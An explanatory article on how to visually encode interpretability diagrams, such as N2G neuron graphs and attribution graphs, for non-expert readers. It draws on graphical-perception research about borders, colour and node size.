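# Designing visual encodings that explain neural network circuits to non-experts

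## What is a circuit graph, and what must a reader know first?

A circuit graph is a diagram of labelled nodes and arrows that shows part of the computation inside a neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains what a network does by examining its internal components, draw these graphs mainly for one another. Some have recently tried to show them to people with no research training.

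*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a method, N2G, that turns the behaviour of one unit of a language model into a graph. One small example is the graph of a unit that responds to the word "except" when any of several other words, such as "everyone", comes before it. The method colours "except" red and the earlier words blue, joins them with arrows that follow the order of the text, and gives some nodes a bold outline.

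Reading starts at a node with a bold outline, not at the red node, though a newcomer might reasonably choose the red one. The outline marks the earliest word of a sequence that is enough to make the unit respond. Here, the reader starts at "everyone", or one of its alternatives, and moves on to "except". The paper gives this rule in one sentence of its methods section, where the outlined node is called the "end node" because the software stores each sequence backwards. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction. The caption describes the unit as responding to "except" after the other words, while a sentence in the body describes it as responding to "everyone" in the context of "except".

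### The basic vocabulary

A language model first splits a sentence such as "Everyone except Maria left" into tokens, the units of text it processes. A token is often a whole word, but it can be part of one. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". Each model splits text in its own way, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one version of the Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum". In a graph whose nodes are tokens, some labels will therefore be fragments. One graph in Foote and colleagues' paper has a node labelled "idae", which makes sense only to a reader who thinks of zoological names such as "Gekkonidae".

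The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The small model in the N2G work has six layers, numbered 0 to 5, with 3,072 neurons each. A neuron is a unit that computes one number, called its activation, for every token. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its activation is high. In their tests, Foote and colleagues set the threshold at half the highest activation they had observed for that neuron. The "except" neuron is in layer 1. On the sentence about Maria, it should fire at "except" and have low activation elsewhere, which makes "except" the activating token. "Everyone" is a context token because the neuron does not fire on it but needs it, or a substitute, to fire on "except".

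"Maria" and "left" don't affect this because, in models of this type, the computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones. So the context tokens in a neuron graph always come before the activating token.

The word "activation" means different things in different sources, which will confuse readers at first when they move from one to another. Lincroft and colleagues use it for the whole list of numbers that a model holds at one layer and one token position. In the N2G papers, it means the single number from one neuron.

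Neurons are awkward units for explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in an image-recognition model that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Language models have such neurons too. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) includes a graph for a single neuron that has three disconnected pieces, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase.

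Researchers therefore often work with features instead. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that tends to appear in response to one recognisable thing. Olah and colleagues defined it as a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. Current methods find features by training a second model to reproduce part of the original network's computation while keeping only a few of its own units active at a time. In the running example, a feature might stand for "a word that introduces an exception", whichever neurons carry it.

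Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. Their examples come from vision networks, such as one that detects a car by combining features for wheels and windows. In an invented language example with the same structure, a circuit might combine a feature for "everyone" with a feature for exceptions to activate a later feature for "all but one".

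The "except" graph records which texts activate one neuron but leaves out the mechanism that makes it respond, so by this definition it does not show a circuit. Foote and colleagues list circuit discovery among the things their graphs might help with in future. The term "circuit graph" therefore loosely covers two quite different diagrams.

### Two graphs, two meanings of an arrow

A neuron graph, such as those N2G builds, summarises many texts. N2G starts from the passages on which a neuron fired most strongly, removes the words that made no difference to its firing, tries substitutes for the rest and merges the results. Each path through the graph is a sequence of tokens that is enough to make the neuron fire. The graph isn't tied to a particular prompt and doesn't end in the model's answer.

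An attribution graph covers one prompt and one output. The AI company Anthropic (2025), which released software for making these graphs, says they partially reveal the internal steps a model took to reach an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It traces how an 18-layer model completed the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", at 65% confidence. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on the prompt, the possible outputs, and "error" nodes for whatever the auxiliary model failed to reproduce. Two main routes lead to the answer. One runs from "plays" and "sport" to features that promote the names of sports in general, and the other runs from features for Michael Jordan to features about basketball.

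An arrow in this graph has a precise meaning. If a source feature *s* has activation *a* on the prompt, and *w* is the strength of its direct connection to a target feature *t*, the weight of the arrow is

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a* × *w*

and the weights of all the arrows arriving at *t* add up to the total input that *t* receives. With an activation of 2 and a connection of 0.5, the source contributes 1. On another prompt, where the source is inactive, it contributes nothing and the arrow disappears. Weights can also be negative: in the Michael Jordan graph, the basketball features push "basketball" up and push "football" down.

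In a neuron graph, an arrow means only that one token precedes another in the text. For example, "everyone → except" means that the neuron fires when those two words, both already in the text, occur in that order. A reader who interprets the arrow as they would in an attribution graph will wrongly conclude that "everyone" led the model to produce "except". N2G leaves out any token whose identity does not matter, so connected nodes may be far apart in the text. In the graph with "idae", the tokens of "category: reptiles" may come much later than "idae".

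The opposite mistake is to read an attribution graph as a sentence. The arrows in a path such as "Michael Jordan → basketball → *basketball*" run from earlier layers to later ones, and they can join two features at the same token. The path does not list words in the order they appear in the prompt, which never mentions basketball. The layout gives limited help. In one simplified diagram, Ameisen and colleagues put the prompt at the bottom and the output at the top, so readers have to read upwards.

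A missing arrow also means different things in neuron graphs and attribution graphs. If a word does not appear in a neuron graph, then by the method's test the neuron did not need that particular word, at least in the passages processed. In an attribution graph, a word with no arrow to the output may still matter. Ameisen and colleagues gave their model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG", yet "National" has almost no influence on the output in the resulting graph. They guess that the word matters mainly by steering attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. The attribution method takes the attention pattern as given, so its graphs have no arrows for that kind of influence.

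Both graphs are approximations, and they fall short in different ways. Foote and colleagues tested how well each neuron graph predicted its neuron's firing on passages not used to build the graph. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed firings and false alarms and reaches 1 when there are neither, fell from 0.68 in layer 0 to 0.37 in layer 5, where neurons tend to respond to more abstract things in more varied contexts. One problem with attribution graphs is their size. Even after an algorithm discards the least influential parts, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues make these graphs easier to read by grouping features of similar meaning into supernodes, which they draw as single labelled boxes. For instance, the diagram for the DAG prompt merges three features that respond to the word "Digital", because only the word's first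 letter matters there. People choose these groups by hand, so the simplified diagram that a non-expert is likely to see already contains a fair amount of human judgement.

### How a drawn mark carries a fact

A visual channel is any property of a drawn mark that can carry information, such as fill colour, size, shape, position or border width. A visual encoding is the rule that assigns facts to channels. For example, red might mean that the neuron fires on this token, and a bold outline might mean that a path starts here. The reader sees the channels but has to get the encoding from a legend, a caption, a habit picked up from other charts, or a guess.

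Readers who rely on habits from other charts risk misreading a new one, because encodings differ so much between tools. In the neuron graphs of Foote and colleagues, red and blue distinguish two kinds of token, and brightness shows an amount. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a circuit graph in which colour and node size both show how active a feature is. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) uses a circular chart of a chatbot's predicted personality, where colour shows a trait's category and wedge length shows its strength.

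The most important facts here are the roles nodes have in the graph: input, context token, activating token, path start or output. One node can have two roles. "Everyone" is both a context token and a path start, and when a neuron needs no context, the activating token is also the path start. Showing both roles with a single fill colour would require a separate colour for every combination. This is presumably why N2G uses the border to mark a path start and the fill to show the kind of token.

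### Who counts as a non-expert

Neuron graphs were made for specialists. Garde, Kran and Barez (2023), in *DeepDecipher*, put them on a public website for researchers, engineers and developers, and acknowledged that its usability was "broadly untested". Cho and colleagues also say that circuit-tracing tools are not intended for non-experts. Evidence about less specialised readers therefore has to come mostly from studies of other displays, in which "non-expert" refers to different groups of people.

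Eidt and Feldhus tested 18 undergraduates in computer science, most of them with novice or intermediate experience of language models. Lincroft and colleagues worked first with two groups of philosophy graduate students, 13 and then 10, and later ran an experiment with 61 volunteers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They excluded volunteers with a formal background in AI, which meant AI research, work on developing models, a specialised degree or university teaching in the subject. Of the 61, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week. Cho and colleagues also recruited through Prolific, but they accepted only people who rated their own familiarity with generative AI no higher than "aware but don't understand". About 30% of their 90 participants still came from computer science or information technology. Karny and colleagues refer to "non-technical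 users", but the criteria they report for their 80 participants are living in the United States, speaking English and owning a laptop or desktop computer.

Explainable AI research in general uses the term even more loosely. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reserves it for people affected by AI decisions, such as patients, loan applicants and job seekers. The literature review *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) had to count unspecified students and online workers as "lay-users" because some studies reported so little about their participants. Screening can also miss ineligible participants. Lincroft and colleagues excluded four people who had resubmitted the entry questionnaire, changing their stated AI background until they qualified.

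There is decent evidence that beginners do not all read pictures alike, which makes these differences matter more. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) showed 96 people explanations of how a network classified images. Response times and judgements of correctness and helpfulness differed markedly between familiar images and unfamiliar ones, which were numerals in the Kannada script. That experiment concerns knowledge of the subject matter, but for graphs, familiarity with charts may matter just as much. Ten of the 13 philosophy students in Lincroft and colleagues' first group called themselves "not at all" or only "slightly" familiar with heatmaps, a standard display in this field. Computing students have probably met nodes and arrows in coursework, so results from them could easily make a graph look clear when it would baffle a philosophy student.

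*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that differences of this sort may explain many conflicting results in explainable AI. It recommends that researchers report what participants know about the domain, AI and data analysis, and repeat earlier studies with other groups. Lincroft and colleagues met this problem in their own project. Philosophy students gave a pilot version of their tool a mean usability score of 51.9 out of 100, and online volunteers gave the revised version 59.1. The revisions may have helped, but the researchers don't attribute the gain to them because the students also had an instructor in the room and were a different sort of reader.

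## How does a neuron graph show what makes a neuron fire?

N2G builds a neuron graph from passages in Neuroscope, a public database that lists the 20 training passages with the highest activations for each neuron. Each passage is 1,024 tokens long, and much of it is usually irrelevant to the neuron. Before N2G, researchers typically read such passages for a common theme. Foote and colleagues object that this is slow and can produce a convincing theme with no good way to measure whether it is right. A neuron graph is easier to check, because software can use it to predict where the neuron will fire.

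The two N2G papers describe the same main steps but differ in some details. The example below uses their "except" neuron, but the sentences and numbers are invented.

### From a long passage to a short sequence

Suppose a neuron's activation peaks at 2.4 on the word "except" in the sentence "The hall was quiet because everyone here except Maria had left". N2G removes the text after "except", then the text before it. On "except" alone, the activation is 0.2. N2G then restores the earlier tokens one at a time, moving left, until the activation is at least half its original value, or 1.2. "Here except" gives 0.3 and "everyone here except" gives 2.0, so N2G stops there, keeping three of the eleven words.

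How much text remains depends on the layer. Foote and colleagues removed context step by step for 100 neurons in each layer, and neurons in later layers needed much more context on average. Individual neurons' activation tended to jump when an important token was restored, which gives some justification for sorting tokens into important and unimportant ones.

That sorting is the next step. N2G replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank padding token, which is called masking, and measures the activation again. In the first paper, the importance of a token is

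*I* = 1 − *a*(masked) / *a*(original)

where both activations are those on "except". A token that makes no difference scores 0, and a token without which the activation vanishes scores 1. If masking "everyone" reduces the activation from 2.0 to 0.4, its importance is 1 − 0.4/2.0 = 0.8. If masking "here" reduces it only to 1.6, the importance of "here" is 0.2. Foote and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.75 worked well, so N2G keeps "everyone" and ignores "here".

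The second paper appears to print this formula with the ratio upside down. As printed, it would give "everyone" a score of −4 and "here" a score of −0.25, so the more important token would score lower and neither could pass a positive threshold. This is probably a misprint, because the second paper's explanation of the formula in words matches the first paper.

The threshold is strict. If masking a token cuts the activation by more than half, from 2.0 to 0.8, the token has an importance of 0.6, and N2G still ignores it. The method also ignores tokens that lower the neuron's activation. If masking a token raised the activation from 2.0 to 2.6, its importance would be −0.3. A token missing from the graph may therefore still raise or lower the activation.

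Finally, N2G finds substitutes for each important token by masking it and using a helper language model to predict which other words would fit there. The first paper uses BERT and the second uses DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version. Both use the words on either side of the gap. Suppose the helper predicts "everybody", "nobody" and "guests" in place of "everyone". In the second paper's procedure, N2G runs each new sequence through the original model and keeps those with at least half the activation of the pruned sequence. Here that threshold is 1.0, so "everybody" (1.9) and "nobody" (1.7) stay and "guests" (0.7) is dropped. Some words in a finished graph may therefore come from the helper model and not from any passage in the database.

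### Why an "end" marks the start of a phrase

N2G stores the sequences in a trie, a tree in which sequences that start the same way share a branch. A trie of the words "car", "cart" and "cat" has a single branch for "ca", which splits into "r" and "t". It needs a marker after "car" to show that a word can end there even though the branch continues to "cart". In N2G, this marker is the termination node, or "end node" in the second paper.

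The sequences go into the trie backwards, so the opening they share is the activating token. N2G also divides each activation by the highest value observed for that neuron in the training data. If that value is 2.5, the activation of 2.0 becomes 0.80. Adding a second invented passage, which begins "All except two" and has an activation of 2.2, gives this trie:

```
except
├── (any token)
│   ├── everyone     END 0.80
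│   ├── everybody    END 0.76
│   └── nobody       END 0.68
└── all              END 0.88
```

The entry "(any token)" is an "ignore" node. It stands where "here" stood and matches whatever word is in that position.

Storing the sequences backwards makes it easy to predict whether the neuron will fire on a particular token. The software first looks for that token at the top of the trie. Most tokens aren't there, so the search ends immediately. If the token is there, the software works backwards through the preceding tokens one by one until it reaches an end node or fails to find a match. For "except" in "nobody else except Tom", it finds "except", passes over "else", matches "nobody" and predicts an activation of 0.68.

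The software's search ends at "nobody", which is where the phrase starts for a person reading from left to right. If a legend copied the term "end node", readers would look at the wrong end of the phrase.

### What each mark means

N2G draws the trie by removing the ignore and end nodes and merging identical tokens at the same depth, which can introduce new errors. In the example, the drawing shows four blue nodes, "everyone", "everybody", "nobody" and "all", each with a bold outline and an arrow to a red "except" node.

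A bold outline marks a node that was joined to an end node in the trie. Because the outline varies independently of the red or blue fill, there are four combinations:

| Fill | Outline | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | Bold | A context token that can begin a sufficient sequence | "everyone" in "everyone except" |
| Blue | Plain | A context token that needs an earlier token as well | "but" in "all but one", for a neuron that fires on "one" |
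| Red | Plain | An activating token that needs context | "except" |
| Red | Bold | An activating token that is sufficient alone | "excluding", for a neuron that fires on it in any context |

The last row follows from the pruning step. If the neuron keeps at least half its activation on "excluding" after all the earlier text is removed, N2G restores none of that text. The sequence is then one token long, so the end node sits directly below the activating token. Foote and colleagues report that neurons in layer 0 sometimes need no context.

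A node can also have both a bold outline and arrows leading into it. Suppose "except" was enough by itself in another passage. The trie would then have an end node directly below "except" as well as the longer branches, and the drawing would show "except" in red with a bold outline, still connected to "everyone". This means that the short sequence and the longer one are each enough to make the neuron fire, possibly at different strengths. When several sequences match, the first paper predicts the activation stored for the longest match, and the second predicts the highest activation among all the matches.

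Brightness shows activation in red nodes and importance in blue ones. A value of 0.8 means the activation reached 80% of the highest value observed if the node is red, or that masking the token removed 80% of the activation if it is blue. N2G drops every context token with an importance below 0.75, so unless the software stretches the colours, all the blue nodes will fall in the top quarter of the range and look similar. Neither paper explains which value a merged node displays when the same word had different scores in different passages.

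Some facts about a neuron appear only in the graph's layout. Foote and colleagues describe a graph in which every path runs through the token "out". The neuron doesn't fire on "out", but it never fires without it, so they call "out" a "core" token. No mark identifies it as one, so a reader has to notice that it is the bottleneck between many possible earlier tokens and two activating ones.

Rules that apply to any word are even harder to show. In the second paper, one neuron seems to respond to almost any token in a repeated sequence, such as "ab" followed later by "ab". Its graph lists many unrelated words, and the reader has to work out that the repetition is what matters. The researchers found this neuron by using software to search for graphs in which the same token appears both as context and as an activating token. This pattern is simple to query but probably easy to miss by eye.

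### How well does the graph predict the neuron?

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in their six-layer model. This took about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. They used ten of each neuron's 20 passages to build the graph and the other ten to test it.

They compared the graphs with two simpler methods that used the same passages. A token lookup stores the tokens the neuron fired on and ignores context, so it would predict a firing at every "except". An n-gram lookup also stores the five tokens before each of those tokens and requires an exact match. In the results below, precision is the share of predicted firings that were correct, and recall is the share of actual firings that the method predicted. F1 combines the two. Each figure is an average over all the neurons in a layer.

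| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | N-gram lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G has the best F1 in every layer. The token lookup amounts to a list of red nodes, so comparing it with N2G gives a rough idea of what the blue nodes contribute. In layer 0, the token lookup has a precision of 0.45, against 0.67 for N2G, but its recall is slightly higher, at 0.89. The context therefore prevents many false alarms but causes N2G to miss slightly more firings. The n-gram lookup is almost always right when it predicts a firing in layer 0, with a precision of 0.97, but it finds only 13% of the firings. Foote and colleagues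 take this high precision as a sign that their graphs don't capture all the context that matters.

The graph's predictions are reasonably reliable for neurons in the first two layers, where about two predicted firings in three are correct. In layer 5, more than 60% of the predicted firings are false alarms, and the graph misses about a third of the real ones. The encoding doesn't show this difference. The outline around a path start is as bold in layer 5 as in layer 0, although the claim that the sequence is sufficient to make the neuron fire is much less reliable in layer 5. A designer could fix this easily by printing each graph's F1 score next to it, since N2G can calculate one for every neuron.

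Foote and colleagues say that N2G works better for neurons that respond to syntax, such as an "if" statement with a closing bracket in program code, than for those that respond to meaning. They contrast a typical layer 0 graph, in which one of a few possible earlier tokens is enough context for the neuron to fire, with a layer 3 graph for something like software licensing, whose paths are longer and more intricate.

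These scores may overstate how well the drawing predicts a neuron's firing, for two reasons. First, the test passages came from the 20 that excite each neuron most, so the scores don't cover weaker activations or ordinary text, where there are many more opportunities for false alarms. Second, the researchers tested the trie, which contains information that the drawing leaves out. In the invented trie above, an ignore node stands for one token, so "everyone" has to be exactly two places before "except". On "everyone except Maria", the software would match "everyone" to the ignore node, look for another context word before it, and predict no firing. A person looking at the drawing would see an arrow from "everyone" to "except" and predict that the neuron fires. The person may well be right, but the scores don't measure predictions made from the drawing.

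All the measurements in the two N2G papers compare a graph with a neuron. Neither paper tests readers, so neither shows whether experts or non-experts understand the colours or the outline.

### How researchers have used N2G since 2023

The graphs were first put to further use as an index on the DeepDecipher website, which published them for one model. Users can search the graphs for a token to find the neurons that respond to it or depend on it. In that model, Garde and colleagues found eight neurons that respond to "apple". From the graphs, they judged that five concerned the company and two the fruit, and that one was ambiguous. The context nodes help readers tell the two meanings apart, which they could not do from the word "apple" alone. Common words give less manageable results, such as the 1,976 neurons returned for "the".

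As interpretability research moved from neurons to features, researchers began applying N2G to features too. They often find features with an auxiliary model called a sparse autoencoder. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) needed a cheap way to check whether features had simple explanations. An earlier method used GPT-4 to predict activity from an English description, but its score depended too heavily on recall. One feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an explanation that covered every "stop" still scored well. Measuring precision with GPT-4 was extremely expensive, so the researchers used a modified N2G instead.

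This version starts from a random sample of up to 16 passages in which the feature is active, instead of only the strongest ones. It finds the shortest sequence that keeps at least half the activation, then tests whether any position can be replaced with a wildcard, which serves the same purpose as the ignore node. It also checks whether the feature depends on the sequence's position in the text. The resulting scores helped compare autoencoder designs. With these explanations, features from a design that keeps only a fixed number of units active had more than 1.5 times the recall of features from an older design, with only slightly worse precision.

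Gao and colleagues also replaced the features' real activity with N2G's predictions and measured how well GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, still predicted text. N2G's explanations recovered more of the model's performance than a simple account based on pairs of adjacent tokens, but the researchers say N2G can capture only very simple patterns. They also show the results as passages of text, with green highlighting where the feature was active and underlining where N2G predicted it would be. Readers can see the hits and misses directly, with no path to follow.

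In 2026, *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues) applied N2G to features that describe whole steps in a model's reasoning instead of single tokens. F1 ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the dataset and on how much activity the autoencoder allowed. These scores can't be compared directly with scores for neurons, because F1 depends on how often a feature is active. In the version based on the Qwen model, an average of 29% of the feature dimensions were active on a set of school mathematics problems. A rule that always predicted activity would have an F1 of about 0.45 for a feature active in 29% of cases, but almost zero for a neuron that fires on one token in a thousand. Yang and colleagues then gave the N2G patterns to a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote a label of three to six words for each feature. Readers of the paper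 see those labels and a chart of categories, so only software needs to interpret the neuron graph.

*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) uses rules instead of graphs to describe features in GPT-2 small's attention layers. Like Foote and colleagues' N2G paper, it scores these descriptions on whether they predict when a feature is active. Under one typical rule, a feature becomes active on "then" if "If" appeared anywhere earlier. As with N2G, the predictions were generally worse in higher layers.

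Friedman and colleagues also looked for "absence rules", in which an additional word prevents the response. In their example, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but "Montreal" followed by "speaks" suppresses it. They found signs of such rules for more than a quarter of the features even in the first layer. Their features are not N2G's neurons, but if neurons behave similarly, the neuron graph has no way to show these rules. A suppressing word gets a negative importance score and becomes an ignore node, so a reader could find a complete path in a text, from bold outline to red fill, and wrongly conclude that the neuron fires.

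Neuron graphs are also limited by their reliance on exact tokens. Both N2G papers propose matching concepts instead, and *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a notation that can do this. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches the forms of a word, such as "color" and "coloring", and a "field" matches a category, such as the names of colours. A description of the "except" neuron could use one field for words like "everyone" and "nobody", followed by the symbol "except", whereas a neuron graph needs a separate node for every word.

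When GPT-4o mini wrote and evaluated the descriptions, this notation was about as accurate as ordinary English. It was also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods of writing English descriptions. Boggust and colleagues also tested the notation with readers, and report that it helped them form accurate ideas of what features respond to.

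## What can a node's border, colour and size tell a reader?

Different visual channels suit different kinds of facts. An amount, such as a neuron's activation, needs a channel with an obvious order from less to more. A category, such as "activating token", needs a channel whose values look different without looking ranked. A yes-or-no fact, such as whether a node is a path start, needs only two values, provided readers notice the difference and know what it means.

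The French cartographer Jacques Bertin made the first systematic list of channels in the 1960s. Guo, Huang and Laidlaw, in *Representing Uncertainty in Graph Edges*, list his seven as position, size, shape, brightness, hue, orientation and grain. Later writers added saturation, fuzziness and transparency, among others. Borders are not listed separately, but their thickness is a kind of size and their dash pattern is a kind of grain, so predictions about borders rely heavily on experiments with other marks.

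### Which channels suit amounts, and which suit categories?

Bertin did not test his channels on readers. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed a ranking of visual features by how accurately people read amounts from them, and tested part of it. The last column below applies their ranking to node graphs.

| Rank | What the reader judges | Possible use in a node graph |
|---|---|---|
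| 1 | Position along a common scale | Nodes lined up against an axis |
| 2 | Position along identical but unaligned scales | A small framed bar inside each node |
| 3 | Length, direction, angle | Border thickness, arrow direction |
| 4 | Area | Node size |
| 5 | Volume, curvature | Curve of an arrow |
| 6 | Shading, colour saturation | Brightness of a fill |

Cleveland and McGill left out hue and texture because neither has one obvious order from small to large. They thought both might work better for categories.

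In one of their experiments, people looked at bar charts and estimated what percentage the smaller of two marked bars or segments was of the larger. Some pairs allowed a comparison of positions on the same scale, while others left only lengths to compare. In the other experiment, people compared slices of pie charts, which depends mainly on angle, or bars with a common baseline. The measure of error was

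log₂( |judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8 )

so a difference of 1 on this scale means a doubling of the error. Average errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as those for position, and errors for angle were about twice as large. Very large errors were 5.3 times as common with length as with position, and 7.3 times as common with angle.

Each analysis covered 51 people. Some had technical jobs and training, and the rest were women, mostly housewives, without much technical experience. Cleveland and McGill detected no difference in accuracy between the two groups. This is encouraging for non-experts, but participants didn't need to know what the bars stood for to do the task.

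The two experiments did not test area or shading. A follow-up, *An experiment in graphical perception*, compared six judgements and found area the least accurate. Shading's low rank is based on reasoning and older psychophysical research. The order may also depend on the task. When McColeman, Yang and colleagues asked people to reproduce two, four or eight marks after a brief look at a chart, the classic ranking did not hold. Readers of a neuron graph rarely need to estimate ratios, so a designer shouldn't assume the ranking applies to every task.

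Jock Mackinlay extended the ranking to categories in 1986, again using earlier psychophysical results. He ranked position first for every kind of data, but ranked hue second for categories and last among the usable channels for amounts. Tamara Munzner's textbook *Visualization Analysis and Design* (2014) similarly separates channels that show how much from channels that show what kind. Lecture slides by Koop (2022) add two rules common in the field. Under the expressiveness principle, a chart should show all of the data and nothing more, so it should not make categories look ordered. Under the effectiveness principle, the most important facts should be the most noticeable.

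N2G follows the expressiveness principle by using red and blue for two kinds of token. Using five shades of one colour for five node roles would break it, because readers would look for a scale from least to most. Brightness can show which activations are higher, but readers judge it poorly. A small bar in a frame of fixed height should work better. Cleveland and McGill recommend this because readers can judge both the filled and empty parts of the frame.

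Position is the best channel, but it is harder to use. Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science* that a node's position in a typical network drawing does not directly encode a value. A layout algorithm chooses the position, often to keep connected nodes close together. They also say that research on graphical perception has neglected networks, and that most designs still rely largely on intuition and layout optimisation.

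### Do readers notice a thick border?

The most direct evidence comes from Gopal's (2017) dissertation, *On Biological Network Visualization*. Gopal recruited over 100 people online, most of them aged 25 to 34, highly educated and without experience of networks. They saw a series of four-node networks and clicked on "the most noticeable node" or edge. The nodes varied in size, shape, colour and border. A node had either no border or a black one between 1.5 and 4.5 pixels wide.

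Gopal then trained a statistical model to predict which nodes people chose. It was right about 73% of the time on a sample in which half the nodes had been chosen. The numbers below show how much the model's predictions depended on each channel.

| Channel | Importance in the model |
|---|---|
| Border width | 0.050 |
| Node size | 0.035 |
| Colour saturation | 0.015 |
| Colour brightness | 0.013 |
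| Hue | 0.007 |
| Shape | 0.001 |

Border width had the strongest effect on which node participants chose, and its effect grew faster as the border got thicker. The effect of node size levelled off as nodes got larger. Consistent with this, one participant said they chose a node for its "thick rim". Others mentioned red, a central position or strong contrast with the neighbouring nodes.

This is good evidence that a thick black border attracts attention in a very small drawing, but people may have been responding to darkness or size rather than thickness. Gopal notes that a thick border can turn much of a small node black and make the node look bigger. He doesn't expect the results to apply to large networks.

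Another problem is that bold outlines may be common in a neuron graph. In the invented "except" graph, all four context nodes have bold outlines because they start paths, and only the activating node has a plain one. The plain outline makes this red node stand out, and newcomers are already tempted to start from it. One of Gopal's participants described something similar with edges, saying that a green edge would have stood out more without a second green edge "diluting the prominence".

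According to feature integration theory, which Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade proposed in 1980, people quickly find an item that differs from all the others in one basic feature, however many others there are. Finding a combination of features takes longer because people have to inspect items more or less one by one. A single bold outline among plain ones should therefore be easy to find. A red node with a bold outline, which in N2G marks a token sufficient on its own, should take longer to find if the graph also contains plain red nodes and bold blue ones. These are predictions, since nobody appears to have measured how long people take to find a bold-bordered node as the number of nodes grows.

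### How many widths or dash patterns can people tell apart?

Guo and colleagues (2015) measured something similar for edges. In a pilot, five people saw a target line and five candidates for two seconds, then picked the candidate that matched. The researchers started with five levels as far apart as possible on each channel and moved them closer together until accuracy fell. For both width and grain (how broken up a line looks), they found five levels that people matched with just over 98% accuracy.

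Five line widths is probably the practical upper limit, because participants could compare the lines directly, without having to remember a legend or search a crowded drawing. In a pilot search task, people took two to three times as long to respond correctly to the middle level as to the thinnest or thickest lines, or to the equivalent extremes on other visual channels, and the researchers dropped the middle level from the main study. Munzner's textbook is more cautious and recommends line width for about three or four values.

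The size of the step matters as well. Weber's law, which Cleveland and McGill use to explain the framed bar, holds that the smallest difference people can reliably detect is proportional to the size of the thing they are judging:

*d*(*x*) = *k* × *x*

Under Weber's law, widening a node's border from 1 pixel to 2 should be about as noticeable as widening it from 3 to 6, and much more noticeable than widening it from 3 to 4. Designers should therefore choose border widths by their ratios. However, the law may need adjusting for very small values, and borders are usually only a few pixels wide.

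N2G needs only two widths, well within these limits. Adding a third width for some other role would be risky, because the middle of three widths is hard to find. Dash patterns have less room on a node than on a long edge. A circle 20 pixels across has a circumference of about 63 pixels, enough for six dashes of 6 pixels with gaps of about 4. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Gopal tested dashed borders on nodes.

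### Can readers separate the border from the fill?

A border and a fill can show two independent facts only if readers can attend to one and ignore the other. The psychologist Wendell Garner placed pairs of channels on a range from "separable", where this is easy, to "integral", where variation in one channel interferes with judging the other. Bertin thought size and brightness were especially hard to ignore because they affect how visible a mark is.

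In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues tested 20 students with little experience of graph drawings. Each graph had 18 nodes and 25 edges, and each edge showed a strength and how certain that strength was. Width, hue or saturation showed strength, while lightness, fuzziness, grain or transparency showed certainty. Participants either searched for an edge with a given value or judged which of two graphs had the higher average.

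People judged an edge's certainty from its lightness 14.6% more accurately when its width showed strength than when its hue did, which suggests that width and lightness are fairly easy to separate. A node's border and fill should be at least as easy to separate because they occupy different parts of the node, although no experiment here confirms it. People also judged strength most accurately from width when they searched for a single edge, but least accurately from width when they compared whole graphs. Finding the start of a path is a search task, so it favours width.

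N2G's fill looks more doubtful, because it shows the kind of token by hue and an amount by brightness, a pairing that caused interference in Guo and colleagues' experiment. The problem may be milder in N2G, because its red and blue are easier to distinguish than the experiment's five hues between green and blue. Readers can probably tell the two kinds of token apart, but they may find it harder to compare the brightness of a red node with that of a blue one. They have no reason to compare the two, since brightness stands for a different quantity in each colour, but nothing in the drawing discourages it.

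Fuzziness made width harder to read. When people judged strength and the levels were far apart, they read width 21.7% more accurately if certainty was shown as lightness rather than fuzziness. Designers should probably avoid a soft glow around a selected node if border width already has a meaning.

### Small nodes, dark fills and colour vision

A thick border leaves less room for a node's fill colour, especially when the node is small. If software centres a 4.5-pixel black border on the edge of a circle 30 pixels across, the border covers about 45% of the drawn mark. On a circle 15 pixels across, the same border covers 71%, leaving little colour for a reader to judge.

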